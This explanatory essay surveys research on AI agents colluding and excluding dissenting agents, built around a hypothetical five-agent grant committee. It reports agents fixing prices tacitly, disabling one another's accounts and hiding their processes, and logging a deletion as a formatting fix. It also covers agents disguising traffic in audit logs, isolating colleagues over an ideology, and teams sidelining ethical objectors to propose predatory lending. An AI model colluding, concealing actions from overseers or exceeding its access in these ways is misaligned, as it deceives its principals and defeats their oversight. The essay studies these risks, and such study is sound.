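# Collusion among AI agents that share a goal, and the exclusion of agents that do not

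## What counts as collusion against a dissenting agent

Collusion among AI agents is coordination between two or more AI programs, for their joint advantage, that breaks the rules or the intentions of the people they work for. It often harms outsiders, such as customers when the agents fix prices. It can also harm a dissenter, which is an agent in the same group that does not share the others' goal or objects to how they pursue it. Exclusion is any step that reduces the dissenter's influence, from ignoring it to switching it off.

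*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes three ways in which groups of AI agents fail. Agents miscoordinate when they have the same goal but fail to work together, conflict when their goals differ and they fail to cooperate, and collude when they cooperate in a setting where people did not want them to. A majority that turns on one of its own members combines collusion within the majority with conflict between the majority and the dissenter, which is probably why research on it is so scattered.

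### Agents and the channels between them

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when the software around it lets it act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. The software turns the model's text into actions, such as running a program, and feeds the results back. It may also give the model a memory, usually notes that the model can reread. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

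A multi-agent system has at least two agents that can affect what the other does or knows. Copies of a single model count, because each running copy has its own context (the text it has seen so far) and may have different information or a different task. A large number of agents working at once, often copies of one model, is called a swarm. Agents can be linked by structured requests from one program to another, messages in ordinary language, or files that they all read and write. Many systems combine several of these links. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes one example, the AI Village, a long-running project that Kozobarich followed as an outside observer. Its agents share a goal, each have memory files and a computer, and talk through a group chat, email and shared documents. Votes also carry information, since an agent that sees an early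 tally learns where the majority lies.

A private channel, which only some of the agents and none of the overseers are meant to read, makes collusion easier, but agents can collude without one. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price. With a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. An overseer who reads all the messages may therefore still miss the coordination.

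Reid and colleagues use words such as "want" and "object" to describe patterns of behaviour. An agent "plans" if it produces what we would associate with planning in a person. In this sense, an agent objects when it produces an objection and acts on it, whether or not anything inside it resembles a conviction.

### A committee of five

Suppose a foundation uses five agents to decide on grant applications. Each agent reads each application, writes an assessment in a shared file and votes. The majority decides, but the foundation's rules require the agents to answer every written objection before they vote. Four agents want to approve a grant for an open-source software project. The fifth objects that the budget counts the same equipment twice.

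If four agents on a five-agent committee check the budget, answer the fifth agent's objection in the file and then outvote that agent, the committee has cooperated and nobody has wronged the fifth agent.

Now suppose that one of the four had also noticed the equipment, saw three approvals already in the file, and approved. This is conformity, which *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as the tendency to align one's judgement with a perceived majority. Agents can conform without agreeing to do so or gaining anything from it. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, describes an experiment in which agents converged on one of two meaningless options although they got no reward for agreeing. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models able to solve a set of tasks reliably went along with the group 10.4% of the time, compared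 with the 32% that the psychologist Solomon Asch measured in people facing a unanimous majority in 1951. Within each model, though, conformity was highest on the tasks it found hardest. An agent that cannot work out the budget for itself is the most likely to follow the others, and it may have good reason to, since their approval is some evidence that the budget is sound. But four approvals may then reflect only one agent's independent judgement, which the other three followed.

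Agreement can arise with even less contact than that. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents built on the same model came online together and chose the same name for a branch of their code. Four copies of one model might likewise all approve the grant because they are the same model.

The four agents are colluding if they exchange messages the foundation does not see, agree to mark the objection as answered when it is not, and vote at once. They have then coordinated, broken a rule and got the result they all wanted.

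Scheming, by contrast, needs only one agent. One member of the committee might delete the equipment list before the others read it and log the change as a formatting fix. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) defines scheming as covert misalignment, in which a system's goals differ from the intentions or interests of its developers or deployers and it conceals its activities, objectives or capabilities from human oversight. An agent that openly pursues the wrong goal is misaligned but not scheming. The term also fits an agent that hides its aim from other agents, which matters here because the aim may be hidden from the dissenter.

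### Does collusion have to be secret?

Researchers define collusion differently. Hammond and colleagues find no universal definition but describe it as generally secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also includes secrecy in its definition. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (2025) does not require secrecy and defines collusion as any coordination for mutual benefit that may undermine the system's objectives, fairness or constraints. All three allow for tacit collusion, in which the parties never discuss the arrangement.

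A more formal definition, from Foxabbott and colleagues (2023), depends only on who gains and who loses. Agents collude against a victim if they act to benefit jointly at the victim's expense. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) applies this definition to pairs of agents in a four-player game. Let U be an agent's payoff, π the way the agents play without a secret tool, and π′ the way they play once two of them have it. The pair colludes if U(π′) > U(π) for both of its members and U(π′) < U(π) for the other two players.

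This works well in a game with points. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) objects that it assumes exact knowledge of every agent's incentives, and nobody can write down U for an agent told to "assess applications fairly". It is also unclear what the fifth agent on the committee loses when the others ignore it, apart from its say in the decision.

For the committee, it seems better to count either concealment or a breach of the rules as enough for collusion. Agents can break a rule openly and have it recorded in a log that nobody reads, and that openness doesn't help the foundation. The line between harmful collusion and useful cooperation remains hard to draw, and *Institutional AI* (2026) lists this "boundary problem" among the open challenges. Four agents that settle their votes in private messages may be colluding or saving time, depending on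 what the foundation allowed.

### Four conditions for the full pattern

A purge is the coordinated removal of members because they do not share the goal. For a case to show the full pattern of collusion against a dissenter, four things must hold:

1. Several agents share a goal.
2. The agents that hold it coordinate.
3. They conceal what they are doing, or they break a rule.
4. They act against a member because it does not share the goal.

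On the committee, each of these elements can occur without the others. The four agents may all favour open-source projects, and so share a goal, but still read and vote separately and leave the objection in the file. Two agents can coordinate without a common goal if one wants the software project, the other wants a clinical trial, and they trade votes openly, as the foundation permits. A single agent can commit a breach by reporting that it has read an application it never opened. And an agent whose aim no colleague shares can act against a dissenter alone and within the rules, by openly asking the foundation to replace the fifth agent for voting against open-source projects.

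The causal link in the last condition, marked by "because", is the hardest part to establish. If the four agents have the fifth replaced and it was also slow, its dissent may not have influenced their decision. Comparing how they treated an equally slow agent that agreed with them would help show whether it did.

Most of the evidence meets two or three of the four conditions. For example, *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes an experiment by Shi, Zhang and Yang in which pairs of agents checked each other's work and earned a joint reward for correct verdicts. The agents were told to approve work only after seeing the complete log, but the logs averaged 5,289 characters and the channel carried at most 1,000 per turn, so no pair could follow the rule and still earn the reward. In 94% of the task sequences, the pairs ended up waiving the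 rule. Some negotiated this openly, and in some one agent followed a partner that had gone first. In others, both agents reached the same conclusion without discussing it, so they broke the rule with hardly any coordination. The experiment had no dissenting agent to act against.

Anthropic's researchers gave three copies of a model the job of rewriting the same program, each in a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. The agents disabled one another's accounts and disguised their own processes. This case involves concealment and action against agents with a different goal, but no coalition, because each agent acted for itself.

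Zeng and Rudzicz studied something closer to a coalition. They offered agents a secret communication channel and told them it was unfair to the other players. Ten of twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time, and in the games that followed, pairs with a working channel coordinated against the other players. But the pairs were pursuing a joint advantage without a shared belief, and the outsiders were rivals for points rather than dissenters.

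*Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread from agent to agent, comes closest to showing the full pattern. An agent carrying an ideology of AI supremacy labelled another a "Hostile Artifact" and called for a joint lockdown of the code. An agent with a different ideology treated a colleague's silence as non-compliance and gave the order to "functionally isolate" it. The memory of an agent that had started without any such ideology described traffic disguised in the audit logs as routine maintenance. All four conditions appear across these examples, but the examples come from different agents and do not document a single purge from start to finish. The agents also did not invent the ideologies from nothing, since the experiment included agents already infected with them. An order to isolate an agent is also weaker evidence than actual isolation.

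### Where the shared goal comes from

The four committee members might favour open-source projects because the foundation told them to. In that case, if they push the fifth agent aside, much of the fault may lie in a badly written instruction.

The foundation might instead have given each of them a persona, a description of the character the model is to play, such as "You believe that closed research robs the public, and those who defend it do not belong on this committee." This persona contains an ideology, a goal that comes with beliefs about what is right and who belongs. It already partly prescribes hostility to the fifth agent, so an experiment with such personas measures how faithfully agents play a part more than what they would do without a persona.

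Agents can also come to share a goal without being told to. One agent noted in the shared file that open-source applicants tend to deliver, the others read the note and repeated it, and after fifty applications they were treating it as a policy. Only a goal that arises this way bears directly on whether agents form factions on their own. Real cases can mix the types. In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on another company. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* treats this as unsanctioned coordination, but each agent had started from an evaluation task that people had set.

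### Forms of exclusion, from mild to severe

The mildest form is to ignore the dissenter. The other agents leave the objection unanswered, though the dissenter can still read, write and vote. They need not be hostile to do this. Anthropic's researchers gave groups of four agents shared facts that pointed to the wrong option, and gave individual members facts that pointed to the right one. With most of the models, groups voted for the right option in only 17 to 36% of cases, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Sometimes no one mentioned the decisive fact, and sometimes the agent that held it did not press it against the consensus.

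Discrediting goes further, because it also damages the dissenter's standing in later decisions. *GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three tactics. In false consensus, the attackers repeatedly endorse one another and question whoever disagrees. In targeted suppression, they keep casting doubt on one chosen agent, whether or not it is right. In group exclusion, they reject everything that any non-member proposes. In tests on groups of five with two attackers, coordinated attacks misled the groups more often than individual ones did. Because the attackers were assigned their roles, this is evidence that the tactics work, but little evidence about whether agents would choose them.

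The four can also work around the fifth agent by settling the matter in a thread it does not receive. It still has a vote, but the decision has already been made. They can cut off the access it needs to take part, for instance by revoking its permission to write in the shared file. Finally, they can remove it by having its process shut down or by voting it out, as agents in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposed to do to members of another model family.

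This order follows how much influence the dissenter keeps and how easily it could recover. Harm to the principal may follow a different order, because the foundation would probably notice a missing committee member, whereas a side thread could go on unnoticed for months. Removing a software agent also may not end the dissent, since the foundation can start a fresh copy of the fifth agent within minutes, and the copy, reading the same budget, may well raise the same objection.

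### Exclusion that protects the group

Removing an agent is sometimes right. Suppose the fifth agent objects to every application because it is following an instruction that an applicant hid in a document. Removing it would serve the foundation, even though the steps would look much like a purge. Tao and colleagues build this kind of removal into their defence. One program monitors which agents support or attack which others, and the system puts test questions to the suspects and permanently cuts the outgoing connections of those it confirms as malicious. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) treats replacing agents that have colluded as a natural response and examines whether it works.

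Whether excluding an agent counts as collusion depends on who had the authority to exclude it, what evidence they had, and whether the principal could see it happen. A lone objector may be the faulty member of the committee or the only one still following the foundation's rules, and one cannot tell which from the vote count.

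## How a group of agents comes to share a goal

### A goal from the instructions

Most groups of agents share a goal because a person gave it to them. The goal can be as ordinary as writing a proposal for a client. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents pursue such a goal as scrupulously in a team as they do alone.

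The researchers built a consultancy and a software team, each from copies of a single model, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. In the consultancy, managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and produced a business proposal. The consultancy's ten scenarios were based on US federal enforcement actions, so each client's problem had a profitable solution that a regulator had alleged was unlawful. In the software team, a project manager split the work into tickets, and coders wrote the code and approved one another's changes. One of the team's tasks was to recommend news articles that would get as many views as possible, from a set in which the false articles tended to be more popular. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

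A single agent did the same 12 tasks as the teams. In the consultancy scenarios, it also received the list of roles and simulated a discussion among them, which makes it less likely that role-play alone explains any difference in results. Another model scored the proposals for business value and ethics, using a rubric adapted from Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. In the software tasks, the ethics score depended on how many false articles the system recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed. On average, the teams did better than the single agent on the business goal and worse on ethics.

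The gap was widest in some of the consultancy scenarios. In one, a regional bank wanted more profit from consumer lending. The single agent refused to target the most profitable borrowers because that would be predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and giving them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing offers. It also proposed a compliance plan to minimise regulatory scrutiny. On scales from 0 to 1, Shen and colleagues give the single agent 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and the team 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

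Refusals explain only part of the gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal receives a perfect ethics score, but excluding refusals narrowed the gap only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. Human raters who scored 74 of the proposals blind also found the teams' work less ethical, at 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

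The division of labour seems to have caused much of the trouble. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, while agents that only had to search the web or project revenues did their part without considering what the proposal was for. These narrower agents ignored emails from the agents that objected, then left those agents out of later emails. When an agent refused to take part at all, the others stopped writing to it and passed their contributions among themselves, so the agent that wrote the final proposal was less likely to refuse.

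This is exclusion of dissenters, and it arose while the agents were pursuing an ordinary business goal. It is less clear that they excluded anyone *because of* the dissent, since an agent that refuses to work also has nothing to add to the proposal. Shen and colleagues identified the pattern by reading transcripts qualitatively, and that method can't separate the two explanations. The agents also showed no sign of having agreed to cut anyone off, and each could have independently dropped an address from its own emails.

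The effect also depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the team's ethics penalty shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.142 in the news task. GPT-4.1 showed no comparable penalty because its ethics scores were low even when it worked alone. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, and the Opus 4.5 results suggest that the penalty may be smaller in some current systems, though not in every task.

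The researchers also sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents with different hierarchies and contact lists. Structure mattered much less than the share of agents whose prompts encouraged them to ignore ethics. In many of the consultancies with the best trade-offs between business and ethics, either all the agents had such prompts or none did. A team may therefore work better when its members share a goal, even if the goal is bad.

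### Following the majority

Agents can also converge without a mandate. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia ran the experiment that Öz described, using up to 1,000 agents, and reported it in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026).

Half the agents start with one letter, say k, and half with another, say z. The software picks an agent at random, shows it a list of all the others with their letters, and asks which letter it wants to support. The agent has no memory, and the list omits its own letter. The software repeats this until all the agents agree or each has had about ten turns on average. The prompt calls the others "friends", which might encourage agreement, but the most advanced models behaved almost identically when the researchers tried other wordings, such as "people".

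The researchers describe the state of the group by the average opinion m:

m = (N₊ − N₋) / N

Here N₊ is the number of agents that hold k, N₋ the number that hold z, and N the total. If everyone holds k, m is 1, and if the group is evenly split, m is 0. The probability that the next agent chooses k is then approximately

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so P always lies between 0 and 1. The number β is the majority force. At β = 0 the agent chooses either option with equal probability. The larger β is, the more reliably the agent follows the majority.

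Suppose that an agent with β = 2 sees 30 others with k and 20 with z. Then m = 10/50 = 0.2, βm = 0.4 and tanh(0.4) ≈ 0.38, so the agent picks k with probability ½ × 1.38 = 0.69. This is higher than the 60% of the group that already holds k, so the majority tends to grow. Once 40 hold k and 10 hold z, m is 0.6 and the probability is 0.92. With β = 0.5, the same 30–20 split gives a probability of only 0.55, which is less than 60%, so the majority tends to disappear. The boundary between these two cases is β = 1.

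A group can have a lasting majority without being unanimous. Even when every agent holds k, each one strays with a probability of roughly e^(−2β), or about 2% at β = 2. At that β, a group of 50 has about one stray per round of updates and is often unanimous, while a group of 1,000 has about 18 and almost never is. Full consensus therefore requires a β of at least about ½ ln N, which is roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models β also falls as the group grows, so each model has a largest group that can still agree within a reasonable time.

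| Model | Largest group that reaches consensus |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | More than 1,000 (1,000 was the largest group tested) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Reached it in every run with 50; left out of the tests of group size because of cost |
| Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Never reached it with 50 |

The newest of the ten models in the study dates from June 2024. The limit on group size rose steeply with a model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, so current models may be able to agree in much larger groups, but the experiment did not include them.

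A group of 150 Llama agents failed to agree, so researchers split it. Whenever both letters survived, they separated the agents by letter and started each part afresh, until the parts were small enough to reach agreement. The splits may look like factions forming, but the agents never chose to leave or to expel anyone.

### What agreement on a letter leaves open

An agent can support k without any of the beliefs that make up an ideology. It has no reason to prefer k and loses nothing by switching. It would probably adopt z if it moved to a group in which most agents held z, which is close to the opposite of loyalty to a cause. The experiment also gave agents no way to reward or punish one another, so its results don't show whether agents with k would treat agents with z any worse. Other experiments on favouritism test this directly.

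De Marzo told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that majority-following is an ingredient of coordination rather than coordination itself. He also expects adding goals or rewards to make coordination easier. That seems plausible for a goal that all the agents can pursue together, but less so when the agents start with different goals.

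A follow-up comes nearer to real convictions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the letters with 100 pairs of opinions on subjects such as environmental policy and social justice, and tested nine models. Here agents often had a preference of their own, so the formula needs a second number, the bias h:

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

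A positive h favours the first opinion. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent in an evenly split group picks the first opinion with probability 0.69, so the group drifts towards the opinion its members prefer. If only 10% hold the first opinion, m is −0.8 and the probability falls to about 0.08. Since this is below 10%, the group stays with the second opinion even though its members prefer the first.

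A group of agents can get trapped on the side of an issue it does not prefer if enough of them start there. When groups of 50 agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they consistently moved to the first. When 90% started with the second, nearly every run ended there. Given "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups running the same model settled on renewable energy from every starting point. More than 60% of the opinion pairs could trap a Gemma group on the side it did not prefer, compared with about 30% for the version of ChatGPT that the researchers tested.

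The researchers call the trapped state "misaligned" only because it differs from the opinion the group reaches from an even start, not because one side of the gender question is harmful. Still, the experiment shows that a group can settle on a value-laden position that its members would not have chosen from an even start. In the committee of five, each agent could lean slightly towards judging applications on their merits and still go along with a preference for open-source projects if the shared file already made that preference look like the general view.

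### Larger groups and the preferences of their members

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that the first choices of a group's members do not reliably predict the group's choice. In their game, randomly paired agents each pick one of two words, gaining points if the words match and losing points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five rounds. To study populations too large to run directly, the researchers measured how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then simulated agents with those probabilities.

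In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference the agents already had and sometimes created one where they had none. It could also reverse a preference. Individual Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Agents of all four models started with nearly the same tendencies when choosing between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi populations converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations converged on "his".

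Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had used an earlier version of this game to trace how a preference can arise among agents that start without one. Their Llama 3.1 agents chose between the names Q and M, and at first picked each about half the time. An agent that matched its partner nearly always kept its name, and one that failed nearly always switched. But an agent that had failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time, while an agent with the letters swapped in that history chose Q only 45% of the time. This bias doesn't appear in agents with an empty memory. After a few rounds, it makes M slightly more common, so more agents succeed with M, and the group settles on it.

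Such a tendency decides the outcome more often in larger groups. When Flint and colleagues had GPT-4o populations choose between "White" and "African", 63% of runs ended on "African" in the smallest populations and 100% did in the largest. In small groups, the other word could still win if chance favored it early. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

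De Marzo and colleagues, by contrast, found that large groups struggle to agree. The agents in the word game remember what worked and earn points for matching, while De Marzo's have neither memory nor reward, which probably explains much of the difference. Real agents usually have memories and tasks that reward cooperation, so in this respect the word game is closer to how people use them. But the game is only about words, and Flint and colleagues note that by "misalignment" they mean a departure from the agents' own initial preferences, not a conflict with human values.

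### When a few agents will not move

Ashery and colleagues also tested what happens when some agents cannot be persuaded. They started with populations of 24 or 48 agents that all agreed on one name, then introduced agents that always used the other name. These committed agents converted the whole group only when their share of the population exceeded a certain threshold.

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group held. At 2%, a single agent was enough in a population of 48. In laboratory experiments with people playing similar games, the threshold was about 25%. Llama 3.1 populations that started on their weaker name abandoned it with no committed agents. A group's agreement may therefore be a poor guide to how firmly it holds to what it agreed on, and a dissenter that refuses to yield is sometimes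 a real threat to that agreement.

De Marzo and colleagues found that the change can outlast the agents that caused it. They added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones that favoured gender self-identification, waited until the group had moved to the other opinion, and then removed the stubborn agents. The 50 kept the new opinion. On energy policy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The self-identification result is better evidence that a new opinion can persist than that a few agents can install one, because 35 of the 85 agents were stubborn, a larger share than the researchers' phrase "small numbers" suggests.

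The convention experiments let agents exchange only names. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), 104 agents running on more recent models discuss an election, a financial crisis or an epidemic in ordinary language. Prompts assign a few "extremists" an answer at one end of a seven-point scale and tell them never to change their views. With five extremists in the election scenario, the average answer moved towards their position by 2.8 to 2.9 points for GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus, but by only 0.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

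Chen and colleagues measured the shift against a survey taken before the discussion and ran no comparable discussion without extremists, so they can't show that five agents radicalised a hundred. Alarming news about a bank might push agents towards panic even with no extremists present. Their results give some reason to suspect this. In the financial crisis, the shift was 2.80 points with one extremist and 2.83 with either five or ten. Either a single extremist has nearly the full effect, or much of the shift would have happened anyway.

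Their fourth scenario includes the missing comparison, a version without extremists. Pairs of agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting gives the defector a higher payoff but leaves the pair worse off. GPT-5.5 agents cooperated 95.4% of the time without extremists and 83.0% of the time with extremists that always defected. If five of the 104 agents had always defected and the rest had behaved as before, the rate would have fallen only to about 91%, so the others must have changed their behaviour too. They may not have adopted the extremists' outlook, though, because defecting is also a sensible response to a partner that always defects.

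Training might make agents more receptive to one another's goals. An agent with a large job often delegates parts of it to other agents, called subagents, and a developer can train these by rewarding them for the whole team's performance. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, argues that this makes subagents more receptive to their peers' goals. A subagent rewarded this way gains by adopting a colleague's goal, and the reward may not distinguish goals the developer intended from goals the colleague introduced. One could test the argument by comparing such subagents with others rewarded only for their own work.

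The software team of Shen and colleagues is an example of the behaviour, though not of that cause. One coder wrote an evaluation script that maximised misinformation and asked a second coder to approve it. The second coder had built a more balanced ranking system, but approved the script without mentioning the conflict. Deference like this would let a goal pass from one agent to another without any argument. The agents in *Mind Viruses* that took up an ideology from an infected colleague also acquired beliefs about who was an enemy.

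### When does a group have a goal of its own?

Agents that each have the same goal do not necessarily pursue it as a group. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test based only on behaviour. A group counts as a collective agent if one can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal.

They begin with a single agent. Let U be a candidate goal, written as a function that gives each outcome a value, let c be the circumstances, including how everyone else behaves, and let s be the agent's strategy. In the version they mainly use, the agent pursues U if, for every c,

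s ∈ argmax E[U | s′, c]

This means that no alternative strategy s′ would give a higher expected value of U in those circumstances. The condition must hold when one intervenes to change c, which makes the test causal. A strategy that happens to suit one situation is weak evidence of a goal. If U gives every outcome the same value, any behaviour maximises it, so the researchers also require that the agent's behaviour changes in some circumstances.

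One way to test whether a group acts as a single agent is to model its members as one agent and check whether this simpler model still correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the detailed model. The main example is a common design for learning systems with two components. A critic predicts how much reward each action will earn, and an actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. The critic's only goal is accurate predictions and the actor's is a high predicted reward, so neither aims at the reward itself. Yet together they behave as one agent that maximises it. A group can thus have a goal that none of its members has, and questioning the members one by one would not reveal it.

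The test would also distinguish between two explanations of the committee's votes. Suppose the foundation changes its rules so that rejecting weak open-source applications leaves more money for open-source projects overall. Four agents that jointly pursue open-source funding should then start rejecting the weak applications, while four that each simply like open-source applications, or that copy one another, would keep approving the weak ones.

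De Marzo and colleagues varied where the majority-following groups started, which allows a rough version of the test. A group pursuing "gender self-identification" as a goal should have returned to it from any starting point, but the Gemma agents that began at 90% against it did not. With "renewable energy" they did return every time, so a collective goal would predict their behaviour well. But 50 agents that each strongly preferred renewable energy, with no common purpose, would behave the same way. Telling the two explanations apart would require a situation in which the members could reach the goal only by acting differently from one another.

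## Whether agents favour those who share their beliefs

A group can exclude a dissenter only if its members can tell insiders from outsiders and treat the two differently. Psychologists have studied how little it takes for people to do this, and researchers have since run similar experiments with AI agents.

### Groups that mean nothing

Around 1970 the psychologist Henri Tajfel ran the minimal-group experiment, in which he sorted schoolboys into two groups on a trivial basis, such as which of two painters they preferred. Each boy then divided money between two others, knowing only their code numbers and groups. The boys tended to favour their own group, even though they couldn't give themselves anything and the groups had no history of conflict. This behaviour is called in-group favouritism.

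Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, ran a version with agents and also gave them a shared past. Eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between one peer from its own group and one from the other, and a log recorded what it gave and received. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions, with or without the log and with or without visible group labels. Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

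Let F be the points an agent gives the insider minus the points it gives the outsider. Chen separates two influences on F:

label effect = F(label, no history) − F(no label, no history)

history effect = F(label, history) − F(label, no history)

Suppose an agent treats both peers equally when it sees neither the labels nor the log. When it sees only the labels, it gives the insider four points and the outsider two, and keeps the rest. When it also sees the log, it gives the insider eight and the outsider one. The label effect is the first gap, 2 points, and the history effect is the 5 points that the log adds to it.

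When agents had to give away all ten points, as in earlier studies of this kind, the median label effect was about 6 points across the twelve models that showed a clear effect. It fell to about 2 when agents could keep points for themselves. On GPT-4.1 mini, the label effect fell from 6.23 to 1.84, while the history effect rose from 0.42 to 3.77. The history effect was nearly as large, at 3.49, when the agent chose between two newcomers and knew only their labels.

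Part of this change occurs because agents that keep more points for themselves have fewer left with which to show favouritism. Agents without a history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, while on nearly all models agents with a history kept less than three. The point totals therefore probably exaggerate how much the bias itself changed. But the wording also mattered when agents kept nothing. Deleting the sentence "you receive nothing either way" cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to a quarter. With nothing at stake, a model may simply be acting out what the labels suggest.

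### A stingy insider and a generous outsider

Chen then replaced the rounds the agents had played with scripted ones, to control what each agent had seen. In one script, each group favours itself. In another, everyone splits evenly, and in a third, the agent's own group favours the other group. In the last script below, both groups favour themselves, but one particular insider has always given the agent 0 to 2 points and one particular outsider has always given it 8 to 10.

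| Model | Groups favour themselves | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

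The numbers are values of F, so a negative number means the agent favoured the outsider. All eighteen models favoured the outsider after seeing their own group do so. When the individual's record conflicted with the group's, the eleven stronger OpenAI models sided with the generous outsider, and the four smallest sided with the stingy insider. The agents saw no group labels in these tests, but they could recognise their peers by name. When labels were visible, GPT-4.1 went back to slightly favouring the insider.

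In the societies that played their own ten rounds, GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions. All the copies began by splitting evenly, which gave them an even norm to follow. If a label instead biased the first few allocations and other agents copied them, a 2-point effect could grow much larger. Opus 5.5 seems to resist this, because it copied generosity towards the other group but barely copied favouritism towards its own.

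The results on the weaker models are fragile. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose eliminated the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini, and Chen makes the strong claim about history only for the nine stronger models.

### Belief as the boundary

A dissenter differs from the others in what it believes or wants, which the labels "Blue" and "Gold" do not capture. *Mind the (Belief) Gap* (Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea, 2025) tested the effect of belief directly by recreating a 1966 study with AI agents. In the original, a participant discussed a topic with four people, then chose two of them to have coffee or work with. Of the two people of each race, one agreed with the participant and one disagreed. Random choice would select the two who agreed one time in six. People chose that pair 20 to 40% of the time in the university campus version and about 60% of the time in the version with job applicants.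 Averaged over both versions, GPT-3.5 agents chose it 93% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 agents about two-thirds of the time. Shared belief still strongly influenced the agents' choices when Borah and colleagues replaced race with age, gender or an arbitrary group.

In a second experiment, agents with political personas could consult another agent about a pattern-recognition task unrelated to politics. In at least 70% of cases, they chose a politically similar adviser that was right half the time over a dissimilar one that was right 80% of the time.

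These models are now several generations old. The agents also gave up nothing by choosing one companion over another, and Chen later found that labels have their largest effect when this is the case. Still, the choice of adviser raised the more serious question of whether agents would accept a falsehood because it came from their own side.

Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, gave an agent a persona and a question, then showed it the answers of two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a dissimilar one. The researchers looked at cases where the agent had answered correctly on its own. They define a "tribe coefficient" as

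TC = P(adopts the similar peer's false answer) − P(adopts the dissimilar peer's false answer)

On a set of difficult exam questions, GPT-4o's coefficient was 4 percentage points when the two peers differed only slightly in their similarity to the agent, and 21 points when one peer was almost identical to the agent and the other completely unrelated. With peers that far apart, GPT-4o's accuracy was 53% when both peers were wrong, 58% when only the unrelated peer was right, and 87% when only the similar peer was right. A dissenter that is right may therefore have little influence if the other agents see it as unlike themselves.

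The gap was much smaller, though, when GPT-4o heard from only one peer. It adopted a false answer from a similar peer 38% of the time and from a dissimilar one 31% of the time, so either could easily mislead it.

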